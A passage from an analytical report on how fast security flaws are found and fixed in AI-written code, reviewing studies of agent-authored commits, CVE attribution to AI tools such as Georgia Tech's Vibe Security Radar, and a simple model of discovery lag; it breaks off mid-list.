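| syzbot, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | In bulk | Yes | 8,387 | 26% |
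| Patch the Planet, run by the firm Trail of Bits | In bulk | No | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | No | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | No | 3,216 | 5% |

Bulk reports had low fix rates before AI bug-finding, as syzbot's 26% shows. Big Sleep's AI-generated reports are fixed as often as those from Google's human researchers, so the use of AI alone does not explain the difference. Volunteer maintainers may have time for one well-prepared report a month but not for fifty. The programmes also differ in the software they target and in the severity and validity of their findings, and Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the gap only to how reports are sent. Maintainers also had little time to fix flaws reported in October 2026 before the November count, so the newer programmes' rates are likely to rise.

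Few findings from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, had reached the public record by mid-2026. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's count of more than 23,000 findings with the CVE catalogue and could match only 126 published entries, or about one for every 180 findings. Attackers had exploited one of the 126.

The other findings may still be real flaws. Outside firms confirmed nine in ten of the findings they assessed, although nobody knows whether those were typical of the rest. Timing explains part of the gap. Anthropic announced the project in April, and Garrity's report covers the period to the end of June. If vendors took the usual three or four months to publish a fix, and held back the CVE until then, most entries could not have appeared in time. Developers may also fix a flaw in their own code without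 requesting a CVE, or decide that a finding is too minor to need one.

These unfixed reports make the lifetimes of flaws harder to measure. A confirmed finding ends the discovery lag, even if the people who run the software don't know about it and stay exposed. If an AI system finds a flaw in 2026 and a maintainer fixes it in 2028, studies that use SZZ miss the flaw until the fix, then include those two years in its lifespan. Slow repairs could therefore make it look as if AI had not improved discovery, when the delay came from a shortage of people to write and check fixes.

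### Why quicker discovery can make bugs look older

When a new method begins to find flaws that earlier methods missed, the average age of reported bugs can rise even if flaws now stay hidden for less time, as a simple example shows.

In a hypothetical project, developers add twelve flaws every January. Ordinary testing finds the ten easy ones after exactly a year, but nobody finds the two hard ones. After fifteen years, the project has 30 hard flaws, between one and fifteen years old. The developers then get an AI tool that can find the hard ones too, and they run it every January.

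| Year | Flaws found | Average age when found | Wait for a new hard flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 1 year | No end in sight |
| First year with the tool | 40 | 6.25 years | 1 year |
| Second year with the tool | 12 | 1 year | 1 year |

In the first year, the developers find ten easy flaws that are one year old and 30 hard ones with an average age of eight years, so the overall average is (10 × 1 + 30 × 8) / 40 = 6.25 years. The average rises sharply in the same year that the wait for hard flaws becomes short, and it drops back once the backlog is gone. The number of reports also rises and then falls, so a count that quadruples in one year doesn't show whether the project's code has got worse.

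The effect depends on the tool finding new kinds of flaws. If a tool only doubled the speed at which people find every flaw, they would at first find more flaws with the same mix of ages as before. The average age would then fall as the old flaws ran out. The rising share of old bugs in the data of Lbath and colleagues is therefore consistent with AI systems finding flaws that earlier methods had missed. It is also consistent with people using their tools on old, widely used code because a flaw there matters most.

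Fuzzing also went through a phase of clearing old bugs. Keller and colleagues found that 47% of the bugs they could date were already in the code when the project adopted OSS-Fuzz. The number of new reports declined over time in 94.6% of projects, mostly because this backlog was running out. When Keller and colleagues excluded the bugs from before adoption, the share of projects with a decline fell to 51.9%, hardly more than one would expect by chance, so the overall decline is weak evidence that developers had learned to write safer code.

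Some practitioners expect the current surge to end in the same way, once AI systems have gone through the existing code, but Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly count was still rising in October 2026. Older evidence gives some support to the idea that a backlog can shrink. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed the operating system OpenBSD over 22 years and the Firefox browser over nine, and concluded that both became less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Similarly, GitHub ran the same automated checks on five years of changes to several thousand projects and found that a line from 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as a line from 2016. If that is still true, new flaws would keep appearing after the backlog was cleared,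 and how long they went unnoticed would depend on how often somebody searched the new code.

To test whether the wait has become shorter, researchers could use the same filter as Keller and colleagues and look only at flaws introduced after the AI search began. They could then count how many of those flaws are found within, say, two years and compare that with the count for code from 2020 over the same length of time. A higher count could still mean that the new code contains more flaws, so they would also need to check whether flaws were found earlier within the two years.

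The CVE data of Lbath and colleagues cannot support this comparison yet. They lack the ages of flaws in nearly all software outside the Linux kernel, and records that credit an AI system with finding a flaw do not show whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty code. The records also end on 31 October 2026, when code written after Mythos Preview reached its first users in April was at most seven months old. That is too young to show whether new flaws will go unnoticed for one year or four years.

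## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Security flaws in human-written code commonly last a year or more before somebody repairs them. Most code by AI agents is younger than that, so researchers have followed it for only a few days to about a year after the merge. They can observe when a static analyser's warning disappears, when a later change repairs an earlier one, and when somebody edits a line. These events don't show when somebody discovered a flaw, although a deliberate repair means that somebody had already found it.

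| Study | AI-written code | Follow-up | Human-written code for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 302,600 commits in 6,299 projects | Until the project's latest version | None |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | 6,774 merged changes in 891 projects | 30 days | 5,044 merged changes |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that agents added in 182 projects | Up to 13 months | Lines that people added in the same projects |
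| *Will It Survive?* (revised version) | Lines from 1,467 merged changes in 215 projects | 5 to 12 months | Lines from 1,327 merged changes in the same projects |

Both *Who Finishes the Job?* and *Will It Survive?* use AIDev, a public collection of changes that agents proposed on GitHub. The agents' changes in both studies were merged before August 2025, so the results may not apply to newer agents.

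### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu and colleagues searched for commits whose records name an AI tool, for instance in a line that credits Claude as co-author. They ran static analysers on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a new warning to the commit if it appeared on a line the commit had changed. About one commit in eleven introduced at least one warning. Of the 484,366 warnings, 89.3% concerned "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% concerned likely errors, and 4.7% concerned security problems.

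They then checked whether each warning still applied to the project's latest version. Of the 464,900 warnings they could track, 22.7% did.

| Age of the warning | Warnings tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of warnings still present hardly changes as they get older, although it would fall if all projects cleared their warnings at the same steady rate. One explanation is that most warnings that ever disappear do so early. The age groups also contain different projects, and a few large commits can strongly affect the percentages. For example, the 28,931 likely errors came from 1,650 commits, or about 18 per commit, so deleting a single bad file may clear dozens of warnings.

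A warning can stay in the code even after developers have noticed it, so these figures don't measure how long problems take to discover. Developers may reasonably leave a minor issue, such as an unused variable, unfixed. Some warnings are also false alarms. When two of the researchers inspected 99 warnings by hand, they judged about 14% of them not to be real problems.

A warning can also disappear without anybody noticing the flaw. In data-formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name exactly as the user had supplied it, which may let an attacker run commands on the database. The query stayed in the project for several weeks until the maintainer restructured the code, and it is unclear whether the maintainer had seen the danger. In another project, hysteria2, Copilot wrote a system command in a form that would become dangerous if it ever included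 user input. The title of the commit that removed it mentions improving security, so somebody had recognised the problem. Liu and colleagues count both warnings as resolved, along with every warning in a file that somebody deleted or rewrote.

Their case from Intel's librealsense comes closer to showing how a flaw was discovered. Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script crashed. A maintainer added the definition about three weeks later, in a commit whose title refers to a weekly automated test. If the script ran only in that test, it had crashed about three times before the fix. As with the undefined name in Firecrawl, the flaw was visible from the first day, and the delay in fixing it probably depended on how often the code ran and whether anybody looked at the result.

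The 22.7% also isn't evidence that AI-written code is worse than human code, because Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison. Developers often use AI without recording it, so it's hard to assemble a set of commits that are reliably human. Liu and colleagues did find that the AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

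### Repairs in the first month

*Who Finishes the Job?* looks for follow-up fixes, which are better evidence of a recognised fault than a missing warning. A later change counted as a candidate fix if it merged in the same project within 30 days of the original change, had the type "fix" in the dataset and edited at least one of the same files. Of the 4,505 merged agent changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had at least one candidate fix.

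A language model then classified each pair by whether the later change fixed something the earlier one had introduced. This left 203 changes, or 4.5%. Counting every later fix to the same file would have given five times as many. In spot checks against a human annotator, 90% of the model's positive classifications were correct, which would lower the figure to about 4.1%.

The comparison between agents and people included only changes with 30 days of follow-up by 28 June 2025. Within those 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes and 2.34% of 4,063 human changes had a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes were rare, this means a fix was about 1.6 times as likely. The early cut-off left only four changes by Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot, so the result mostly describes Devin and OpenAI's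 Codex.

The study could only count fixes made in the first 30 days. Half of those came in the first week, for both agent-written and human-written code, but this doesn't show what share of all faults people find within a week. The pace slowed after that, since at a constant pace half of the fixes would have come by day 15, but fixes were still arriving when the month ended. A month is far too short for security flaws. If flaws in agent code followed the four-year curve that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for human-written projects, developers would repair only about 2% of them within 30 days.

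The researchers call their rates minimums. The rates do not count slow fixes, fixes that edit only other files, or fixes merged as part of a change with a different purpose.

The rate may be higher for agents because they introduce more flaws or because people notice agents' flaws sooner. Suppose agents and people each merge 1,000 changes, with 37 fixes for the agents and 23 for the people in the first month, as in the study. If the human changes contain 115 flaws and one in five is fixed in that month, 92 remain. The agents' 37 fixes could still leave very different numbers of flaws.

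| Assumption about agents' flaws | Share fixed in the first month | Flaws at the start | Flaws left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find them as fast as human flaws | 20% | 185 | 148 |
| People find them faster | 32% | 115 | 78 |
| People find them more slowly | 10% | 370 | 333 |

A study that ends after 30 days can't show whether the agents leave fewer hidden flaws than people do or more than three times as many.

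### Repairs over a longer period

Xia and Miller followed code for up to 13 months. For each line, they identified the commit that first changed or removed it, and classified that commit's purpose from its message and the files it touched. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 2.7% of the lines written by humans. Not all of these lines were faulty. For example, a developer who fixes a function by adding an input also has to edit every line that calls it.

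Agent and human lines both received corrective maintenance fastest in the first few weeks. The curve for agent lines rose above the human one early, and then the two ran roughly parallel, so the later months added about as many repairs to one as to the other. If many of the agents' flaws had taken between one and six months to surface, the gap should have kept widening. People may therefore find most of the extra faults in agent code quickly. This reading is tentative because Xia and Miller found no clear difference between the hazard ratio in the first 21 days and the ratio afterwards, and because flaws that stay hidden for more than a year would not appear in their data.

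Their paper gives two figures, 46% and 49%, for how much more corrective maintenance agent code receives. Both come from the same lines of code, but they differ because the two statistical models treat replaced lines differently. Once a developer replaces a line with a new feature, that line can no longer receive a bug fix. The Cox model drops such lines from the count at that point. The Fine–Gray model keeps them in the denominator, so it is closer to estimating the share of all the original lines that end up needing a repair.

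In a made-up example, AI agents and people each write 1,000 lines of code. New features soon replace 200 of the agents' lines and 100 of the people's. Bug fixes then change 12 of the agents' remaining 800 lines and 9 of the people's remaining 900.

| Method | Agents | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines still in place (as in a Cox model) | 12/800 = 1.5% | 9/900 = 1.0% | 1.50 |
| All original lines (as in a Fine–Gray model) | 12/1,000 = 1.2% | 9/1,000 = 0.9% | 1.33 |

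In the real data the two ratios are almost equal, at 1.49 and 1.46. Their 95% intervals run from 1.05 to 2.12 and from 1.02 to 2.08, so the statistical uncertainty is much larger than the difference between them, and the true increase could be anywhere from a few per cent to more than 100%. The Cox ratio is more useful for studying delay because it measures how fast people repair lines that are still in use.

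The evidence on security is less clear. At merge, static analysers gave agent code 1.51 times as many severe security warnings per line as human code. Later security fixes changed agent lines at 1.20 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.82 to 1.75. The true ratio for fixes could therefore be as high as the ratio for warnings, or there could be no difference between agent and human code. If it is close to 1, either many of the extra warnings were harmless or nobody had yet acted on them.

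Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When the agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, commits in the following month had about 8% higher odds of being repairs. The increase was about the same for commits by people alone, so people do some of the additional repair work too.

### Lines that nobody changes

At the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of the agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of the human ones. The agents' lines were younger on average, so developers had had less time to edit them. When Xia and Miller allowed for this and compared lines within the same project, the difference was not significant (the hazard ratio of 1.11 given in the first section, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45). The result varied widely between projects, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

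In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab found that people modified lines written by AI agents later than lines written by humans. The first version of the paper reported a hazard ratio of 0.84. The revised version, which follows 648,959 lines, reports 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. This estimate gives every merged change the same weight, regardless of how many lines it contains. If every line has the same weight, one human change contributes more than 34,000 lines, and the ratio is 0.91, which is not statistically significant.

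The difference appeared after the first two weeks. During those weeks the ratio was 1.01, so developers modified agent and human lines at almost the same rate. The ratio fell to 0.85 between day 14 and day 90, and to 0.65 after that.

Developers may leave an agent's code unchanged because it is sound, because nobody runs it, because they are reluctant to edit code they didn't write, or because nobody has noticed a flaw in it. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, and it was still in place when Liu and colleagues looked. A study of how long code lasts would count that line as long-lived. It would count a line that fails on its first day and is repaired the same afternoon as short-lived, although the discovery lag was only a few hours.

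The type and history of the files explain about a quarter of the overall difference between agent and human code. Developers change test files less often than other files, and test files contained 35.6% of the lines written by the tools Rahman and Shihab call supervised assistants (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), compared with 24.1% of human lines.

Rahman and Shihab also tested whether agent code lasts because its defects surface later. If so, they reasoned, repairs should make up a larger share of the commits that eventually modify it. The shares were 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code, too close to count as a difference, and they saw no sign of defects surfacing later within their observation period. However, the test could only detect flaws found before the end of 2025, because a flaw still hidden then had not led to a repair.

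### Predicting which changes will need repair

If people could tell when merging changes which ones were likely to be faulty, they could monitor only those. *Who Finishes the Job?* tested four signals available at the merge: time under review, number of commits, amount of rework after the first submission, and number of review comments and similar items. Agent changes that later needed a fix were much like those that didn't, though they had spent slightly less time under review and received slightly fewer comments.

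The number of commits in a change was more strongly linked to needing a fix when the researchers compared changes within the same project that touched a similar number of files. In that comparison, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Few changes differ that much, since the typical agent change had between one and four commits. Doubling the commits corresponds to roughly 1.7 times the odds. An agent that needed many attempts to get a change accepted may have been working on a harder problem, or may not have solved it fully.

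Another approach is to predict from the code itself whether anybody will later modify it. In the first version of *Will It Survive?*, a model that used the words in a piece of agent code did this with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.671. This means that, given one randomly chosen piece of code that somebody later modified and one that nobody did, the model has about a 67% chance of giving the modified one the higher score. Guessing would have a 50% chance.

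*Who Finishes the Job?* cites this figure as a sign that the useful information may be in the code rather than in the circumstances of the merge. The revised version of *Will It Survive?* weakens that argument. Its best models based on the code reach 0.70, but a simple model that uses only the file's size and how often developers changed it in the previous three months reaches 0.78. The code models were also slightly worse at locating the lines that would change than a method that simply picks the longest lines. Developers later changed 36.7% of the 10% of lines the code models ranked highest in each file, compared with 39.7% when the longest lines were picked instead.

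All these models predict modification, and about 80% of the files in the study were modified within the year, mostly for reasons other than faults. A file that changed often last month will probably change again next month, regardless of the quality of the agent's work. The models' poor results therefore don't show that faults are undetectable at the merge. A reviewer who looks for faults is doing a different task, and may do better or worse at it than the models did at predicting modification.

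Whether anyone reviewed the code may matter more. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agent changes have no record of a human review. Xia and Miller calculated a hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, comparing how fast developers modified agent lines and human lines. The project characteristic most clearly associated with a high ratio was the share of changes merged without review. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in that share.

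This result is limited evidence about faults because the ratio counts every modification, including new features and tidying, and Xia and Miller did not repeat the analysis for repairs alone. The estimated ratio for a project that reviewed nothing is 1.75 times that for a project that reviewed everything, but the interval runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the result is barely statistically significant. Together, the six characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways. For example, a single developer may be rewriting a young program every week.

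### Which results depend on the method

Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses of how long the lines of code studied in *Will It Survive?* lasted, varying how they tracked, counted and compared the lines. They treated Devin separately from the supervised assistants because developers tend to hand it whole tasks.

The result for the supervised assistants, whose changes came mostly from Copilot and Codex, was fairly robust. Their lines lasted longer than human lines in more analyses than would be expected by chance, both across projects and within them. The size of the difference varied, but its direction changed under only one unusual combination of analytical choices.

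Rahman and colleagues found no reliable evidence that developers modify Devin's code sooner than human code. When they treated each line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses comparing code across projects showed that developers modified Devin's lines sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three of the 22 showed a difference, and assigning the labels "Devin" and "human" at random also produced three. No analysis comparing code within the same project showed a difference. Among changes merged after mid-May 2025, Devin's lines lasted longer than human ones, although this result is based on only 133 Devin changes.

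Tracking errors can be large. One of the researchers read the full history of 299 lines and compared it with what three tracking programs recorded. A program that looks for a line at its original line number was right in only 36% of the cases where it reported a modification. Overall, it reported modifications at about 2.4 times the true rate. The first version of *Will It Survive?* tracked lines this way and reported that developers had modified 53.9% of agent lines and 69.3% of human lines. With a better tracker and other changes to the method, the revised version reports 28.0% and 34.5%.

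Rahman and colleagues compare their study with three others, which seem to contradict each other. Popescu and colleagues followed the first commit of each change for up to three weeks and found that human commits were slightly more likely to keep all their lines. Kraishan counted later commits to the most heavily edited file of each change over 90 days. Code by Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor received fewer of these commits than human code, while code by Codex and Devin received about as many. Sawada and colleagues followed whole files and found that developers mostly changed AI-written files to extend features and human-written files to fix bugs.

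Some of these disagreements may come from the methods. In *Will It Survive?*, agent-written lines had no advantage in the first two weeks, which is most of the period that Popescu and colleagues observed. Their measure also counts a commit as failed if a single line changes, so large commits are more likely to fail. Sawada and colleagues compared the purposes of changes to a file, so their result could hold even if AI-written files needed as many bug fixes as human-written ones but also received more new features.

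The method used to classify commits matters most for corrective maintenance, because that outcome is closest to the discovery of a fault. Rahman and colleagues labelled the purpose of several hundred commits by hand, then compared their labels with those from keyword rules and three language models. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the keyword rules scored 0.38 and the language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about as high as two people labelling the same commits. Only the keyword rules showed that developers modified Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code.

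Classifying commits by keyword can introduce errors that affect agents more than people. *Will It Survive?* searched for "auth", short for authentication, but the search also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents often add to their commits. As a result, 29.7% of the commits that modified agent code seemed to be preventive work such as testing and security, compared with 18.8% for human code. When the search matched only whole words, the shares were 3.9% and 3.5%.

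When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result on corrective maintenance depended on which classifier they used. This makes Xia and Miller's 46% and 49% less certain than the published intervals suggest, but it doesn't refute their finding. Xia and Miller studied different projects over a later period, used a language model for commits that their rules could not classify, and found very high agreement (0.94) between their labels and one researcher's reading of 100 commits. *Who Finishes the Job?* avoids part of the problem because it used a language model to read both changes and judge whether one repaired the other.

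The studies also differ on who maintains agent code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to it, and people opened 27.4%. Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on AI-written files, and Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the modifications to agent code under every method they tried. The figures are compatible if agents mainly repair their own recent mistakes while people do most of the other work. None of the figures show who discovered the faults. If a developer sees a crash and asks Devin to repair it, the project's history lists Devin as the author of the fix and may not mention the developer.

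## Disclosed vulnerabilities traced to AI tools, and those not yet found

Studies that follow AI-written code after it is merged have covered a year or so at most, too short a time for many security flaws to surface. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* instead starts with vulnerabilities already disclosed and searches the history of the faulty code for signs of an AI tool. The cases it identifies are real, but they include only flaws found so far, which may be a small and unusual minority of those in such young code.

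### From an advisory back to an AI tool

"Vibe coding" means letting an AI tool write a program and accepting the result without reading it closely. The Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech began tracking the consequences in May 2025. According to the method page of Vibe Security Radar, its software handles each published security advisory in five steps:

1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability, using links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
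2. Have a language model read the fix and work out what the flaw was and which files matter.
3. Trace the corrected lines back to the commits that wrote them, as in SZZ.
4. Check those commits for the signature of any of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
5. Have a language model judge whether the signed commit really caused the vulnerability.

The last step removes commits that only touched the same file. One remaining case is in a program called MyTube, where a stranger could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey. The lab traced the faulty code to Claude Code.

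The method's first step is to find a public fix, because a vulnerability can't be traced without one. By late March 2026 the lab had scanned 46,831 advisories and knew of a fix for only 24% of them. The same requirement means the method cannot cover closed-source software at all.

Missing signatures are the other large gap in tracing vulnerabilities to AI tools. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Claude Code always signs its commits, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Developers can also delete signatures. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers removed most of the AI traces, and the lab could confirm only about 20 cases.

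Borges and Silveira (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, also look for instruction files and settings that coding agents leave in a project. These can show that a project uses an agent even if the commits are unsigned, but not which lines the agent wrote, so Borges and Silveira keep this evidence separate from direct signatures. Georgia Tech's lab plans to recognise AI-written code from its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors.

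### The counts so far

The lab attributed 6 vulnerabilities disclosed in January 2026 to AI tools, 15 in February and 35 in March. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 more across seven months of 2025, which brings the total to 74. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates that total to 20 March, so the March figure covers less than three weeks.

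Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times as high, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, where the lab can confirm about one advisory in fifteen. The range is an informed guess, because nobody knows how typical such projects are or how many of OpenClaw's other advisories concern AI-written lines. The estimate covers only vulnerabilities that are already public.

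The latest version of the dashboard lists 78 cases, 43 of them rated critical or high, and covers advisories up to 24 March 2026. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian article written after mid-July, still gives the same total and end date. The published count therefore stops just before the surge in severe vulnerability reports, which began in April according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*.

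Zhao attributes the low count, seventy-odd cases among almost 47,000 advisories, to blind spots in detection. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if the count were complete, AI-written code would have to be vastly safer than human code, a conclusion he rejects.

Two further reasons would apply even if all AI-written code were labeled. The lab could trace only the roughly 11,200 advisories with a known fix, and 78 is 0.7% of those. Many of the flaws disclosed today are also older than the tools. Suppose AI tools had written 4% of all new code for exactly a year, with as many flaws per line as people. If half of all flaws are disclosed within 438 days, the median that Li and Paxson found for ordinary software, about 44% of the flaws disclosed today would be less than a year old. AI tools would account for 4% of those, or 1.8% of all disclosures. With GitHub's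 longer figure of 218 weeks, they would account for 0.6%.

The observed 0.7% falls between the two, so it could occur even if AI-written code is not unusually safe. The comparison is crude, since commits are not lines of code and Claude Code's share was smaller earlier in the year. OpenClaw shows that the blind spots exist, but the low total alone would be weak evidence of them.

### The missing lag times

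The lab's software identifies both the commit that introduced a flaw and the advisory that disclosed it, so the lab could calculate the time between them. Neither the dashboard nor the method page gives these intervals.

One entry on the dashboard describes a flaw in OpenClaw's plugin for Synology's chat program that affected only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. When the list of permitted users was empty, the plugin let everyone in instead of no one. If OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, as the format suggests, the flaw was probably in the current version for only a few days. Most of the other OpenClaw entries list all releases before a certain version as affected, so they don't show when the flaw was introduced.

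*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) measures the time from the day someone reserves a CVE number to the day the entry becomes public. Vendors reserve a number once they have accepted a report or confirmed a flaw, so this interval begins after the discovery lag has ended. The measure covers CVEs in general, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

### Does AI fix more vulnerabilities than it introduces?

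In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that predicts whether a person or an AI model wrote a piece of code from the code itself, rather than from signatures. They applied it to commits in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. The CVE data pair the vulnerable code with its corrected version, so the researchers can compare AI's share of the code that introduced vulnerabilities with its share of the code that fixed them.

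Wang and colleagues report conflicting results on whether AI introduces or fixes more vulnerabilities. In one section, AI's share of introductions is higher than its share of fixes in every programming language, by between 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. In a later section on trends, AI's share of fixes is 3 to 5 points higher than its share of introductions throughout 2022, and it stays higher for most of the next two years. There they conclude that AI makes software safer on balance. Both results could hold if the trend analysis sorted introductions and fixes by different dates, but they don't address the conflict.

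The detector is too inaccurate to show whether AI introduced any of the vulnerabilities. In a test on equal amounts of AI-written and human-written code, it was right 71.8% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 29% of the human code as AI-written. The reported share of vulnerabilities introduced by AI is below 25%, so the detector could have produced that figure even if people had written all the vulnerable code.

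The detector also attributes 60% to 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, which is hard to believe for a year when Copilot was new. One possible cause is that all the human code in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so the test doesn't show whether the detector can tell AI-written code from recent human code. If the detector tends to mistake a modern style for AI, it will label fixes as AI-written more often than flaws, because a fix is always newer than the flaw it repairs.

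Even with a perfect detector, this comparison would favour AI while the tools are new. An AI tool can fix a ten-year-old flaw on its first day, but the flaws it introduces enter the data only after somebody finds them. Suppose AI tools begin in January to write 30% of all code, including 30% of security fixes, and make as many mistakes per line as people. If the median flaw takes 438 days to find and developers fix flaws on discovery, only 24% of the flaws fixed that year will also have been introduced that year. AI would have introduced 30% of those, or about 7% of all the flaws fixed. It would therefore seem to fix about four times as many vulnerabilities as it introduces, although its code is no safer than code written by people.

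Static-analysis studies avoid this delay because they count warnings as soon as the code is written. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, ran the analyser Semgrep on each project before and after every commit.

| Who wrote the commit | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
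|---|---|
| AI, by vibe coding | 0.47 |
| A person and AI together | 0.15 |
| A person alone | 0.12 |

All three groups, including people, introduced more warnings than they removed. A study that counts warnings on the day of the commit can therefore make AI's record look worse than a study that counts CVEs disclosed later, even if both counts are accurate.

However, a warning indicates only a possible vulnerability, and an analyser detects only the patterns it has rules for. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used another analyser, CodeQL, to check code that developers had attributed to AI tools. CodeQL identified no known type of weakness in 87.9% of the code, though some of that code may still contain flaws it cannot recognise. It found weaknesses in 16% to 19% of the Python code but only 3% to 7% of the TypeScript, so a comparison between AI-written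 and human-written code can be misleading if the two are in different languages.

AI agents fix real vulnerabilities. Borges and Silveira found signs of agent involvement in hundreds of security advisories, some for high-severity and critical flaws. But nobody has yet shown reliably whether agents fix more vulnerabilities than they introduce.

The abstract of *AI Code in the Wild* also states that flaws introduced by AI persist longer when review is shallow. This would be direct evidence about the discovery lag, but Wang and colleagues do not report how long the flaws persisted.

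### How much the undiscovered flaws distort the record

A list of disclosed vulnerabilities is truncated because it leaves out every flaw that nobody has found yet. In young and fast-growing code, it misses most of the flaws that take a long time to find. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many it omits.

Suppose the number of flaws that AI tools introduce per day doubles every D days. Suppose also that every hidden flaw has the same constant chance of discovery each day, so that people find half of any group within m days, half of the remainder in the next m days, and so on. At the time of the count, the number of flaws introduced a days ago is proportional to $2^{-a/D}$. A share $2^{-a/m}$ of those is still hidden. Adding up over all ages gives the hidden share:

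$$\frac{\int_0^\infty 2^{-a/D}\,2^{-a/m}\,da}{\int_0^\infty 2^{-a/D}\,da} = \frac{m}{m+D}$$

The share found so far is the rest:

$$\text{share found} = \frac{D}{m+D}$$

The lags on the list are also too short. A flaw that takes L days to find can be on the list only if it entered the code at least L days ago, and the number of flaws that old is proportional to $2^{-L/D}$. Among all flaws, lags of L days become rarer in proportion to $2^{-L/m}$. The number of listed cases with a lag of L is therefore proportional to the product:

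$$2^{-L\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{1}{m}\right)}$$

This falls by half every $mD/(m+D)$ days, which is the median lag on the list.

The table uses a D of 182.5 days only as an illustration, which means the rate of new flaws doubles every six months. The values for m come from ordinary software: Li and Paxson's 438 days, GitHub's 218 weeks (1,526 days), and an estimate cited by Lbath and colleagues that others rediscover only 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that pace, half would still be unknown to anyone else after almost 12 years, or about 4,300 days. People who keep vulnerabilities secret probably prefer ones that are hard to find, so the last row is an extreme case.

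| True median lag (m) | Share found so far | Median lag on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 438 days | 29% | 129 days |
| 1,526 days | 11% | 163 days |
| 4,300 days | 4% | 175 days |

The true lag in the last row is about ten times that in the first, but the median lag on the list is only 46 days longer. That median can never reach 182.5 days, however long flaws stay hidden, because in this model half of all the flaws ever introduced are less than six months old.

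This also makes it very hard to estimate the true lag from a list of cases. Suppose Georgia Tech's lab published the lags of its 74 cases and the median was 129 days. Even if the model were exactly right and D were known, the 95% interval for a sample of that size would run from about 103 to 162 days, which corresponds to true medians from about eight months to almost four years.

### Where the model fails

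The formulas assume that growth has always had the same pace, but AI coding agents are recent. If they had introduced their first flaws only a year before the count, people would have found 19% of the total if the median lag were 438 days, and 6% if it were 1,526 days. The undiscovered share would then be larger than in the table.

Some flaws are also harder to find than others, which can make the list even more misleading. Suppose half of the flaws are easy to find, with a median lag of 30 days, and half are hard, with a median of 1,526 days. After long growth at the same rate as before, easy flaws make up 89% of the list, and the list's median lag is about 30 days. A reader would conclude that people usually catch AI's mistakes within a month, even though most of the hard flaws are still in use.

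The chance of discovery also changes over time. If AI bug-finding suddenly doubles it, disclosures jump at once, and the list contains a larger share of existing flaws than the formula predicts.

Some flaws will never be listed because developers rewrite or delete the code before anyone notices them. Others are left out because a maintainer fixes them without publishing an advisory.

Another limitation is that all the values for m come from software that people mostly wrote without AI. The first two describe only vulnerabilities that somebody had found, so they are truncated too. Those two cover the time up to the repair or the public disclosure, which suits the Georgia Tech list because the list includes a case only after both have happened.

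### What a rising count can show

The March count was almost six times the January count. At least four things can raise it:

- more AI-written code
- more flaws per line
- faster discovery and disclosure
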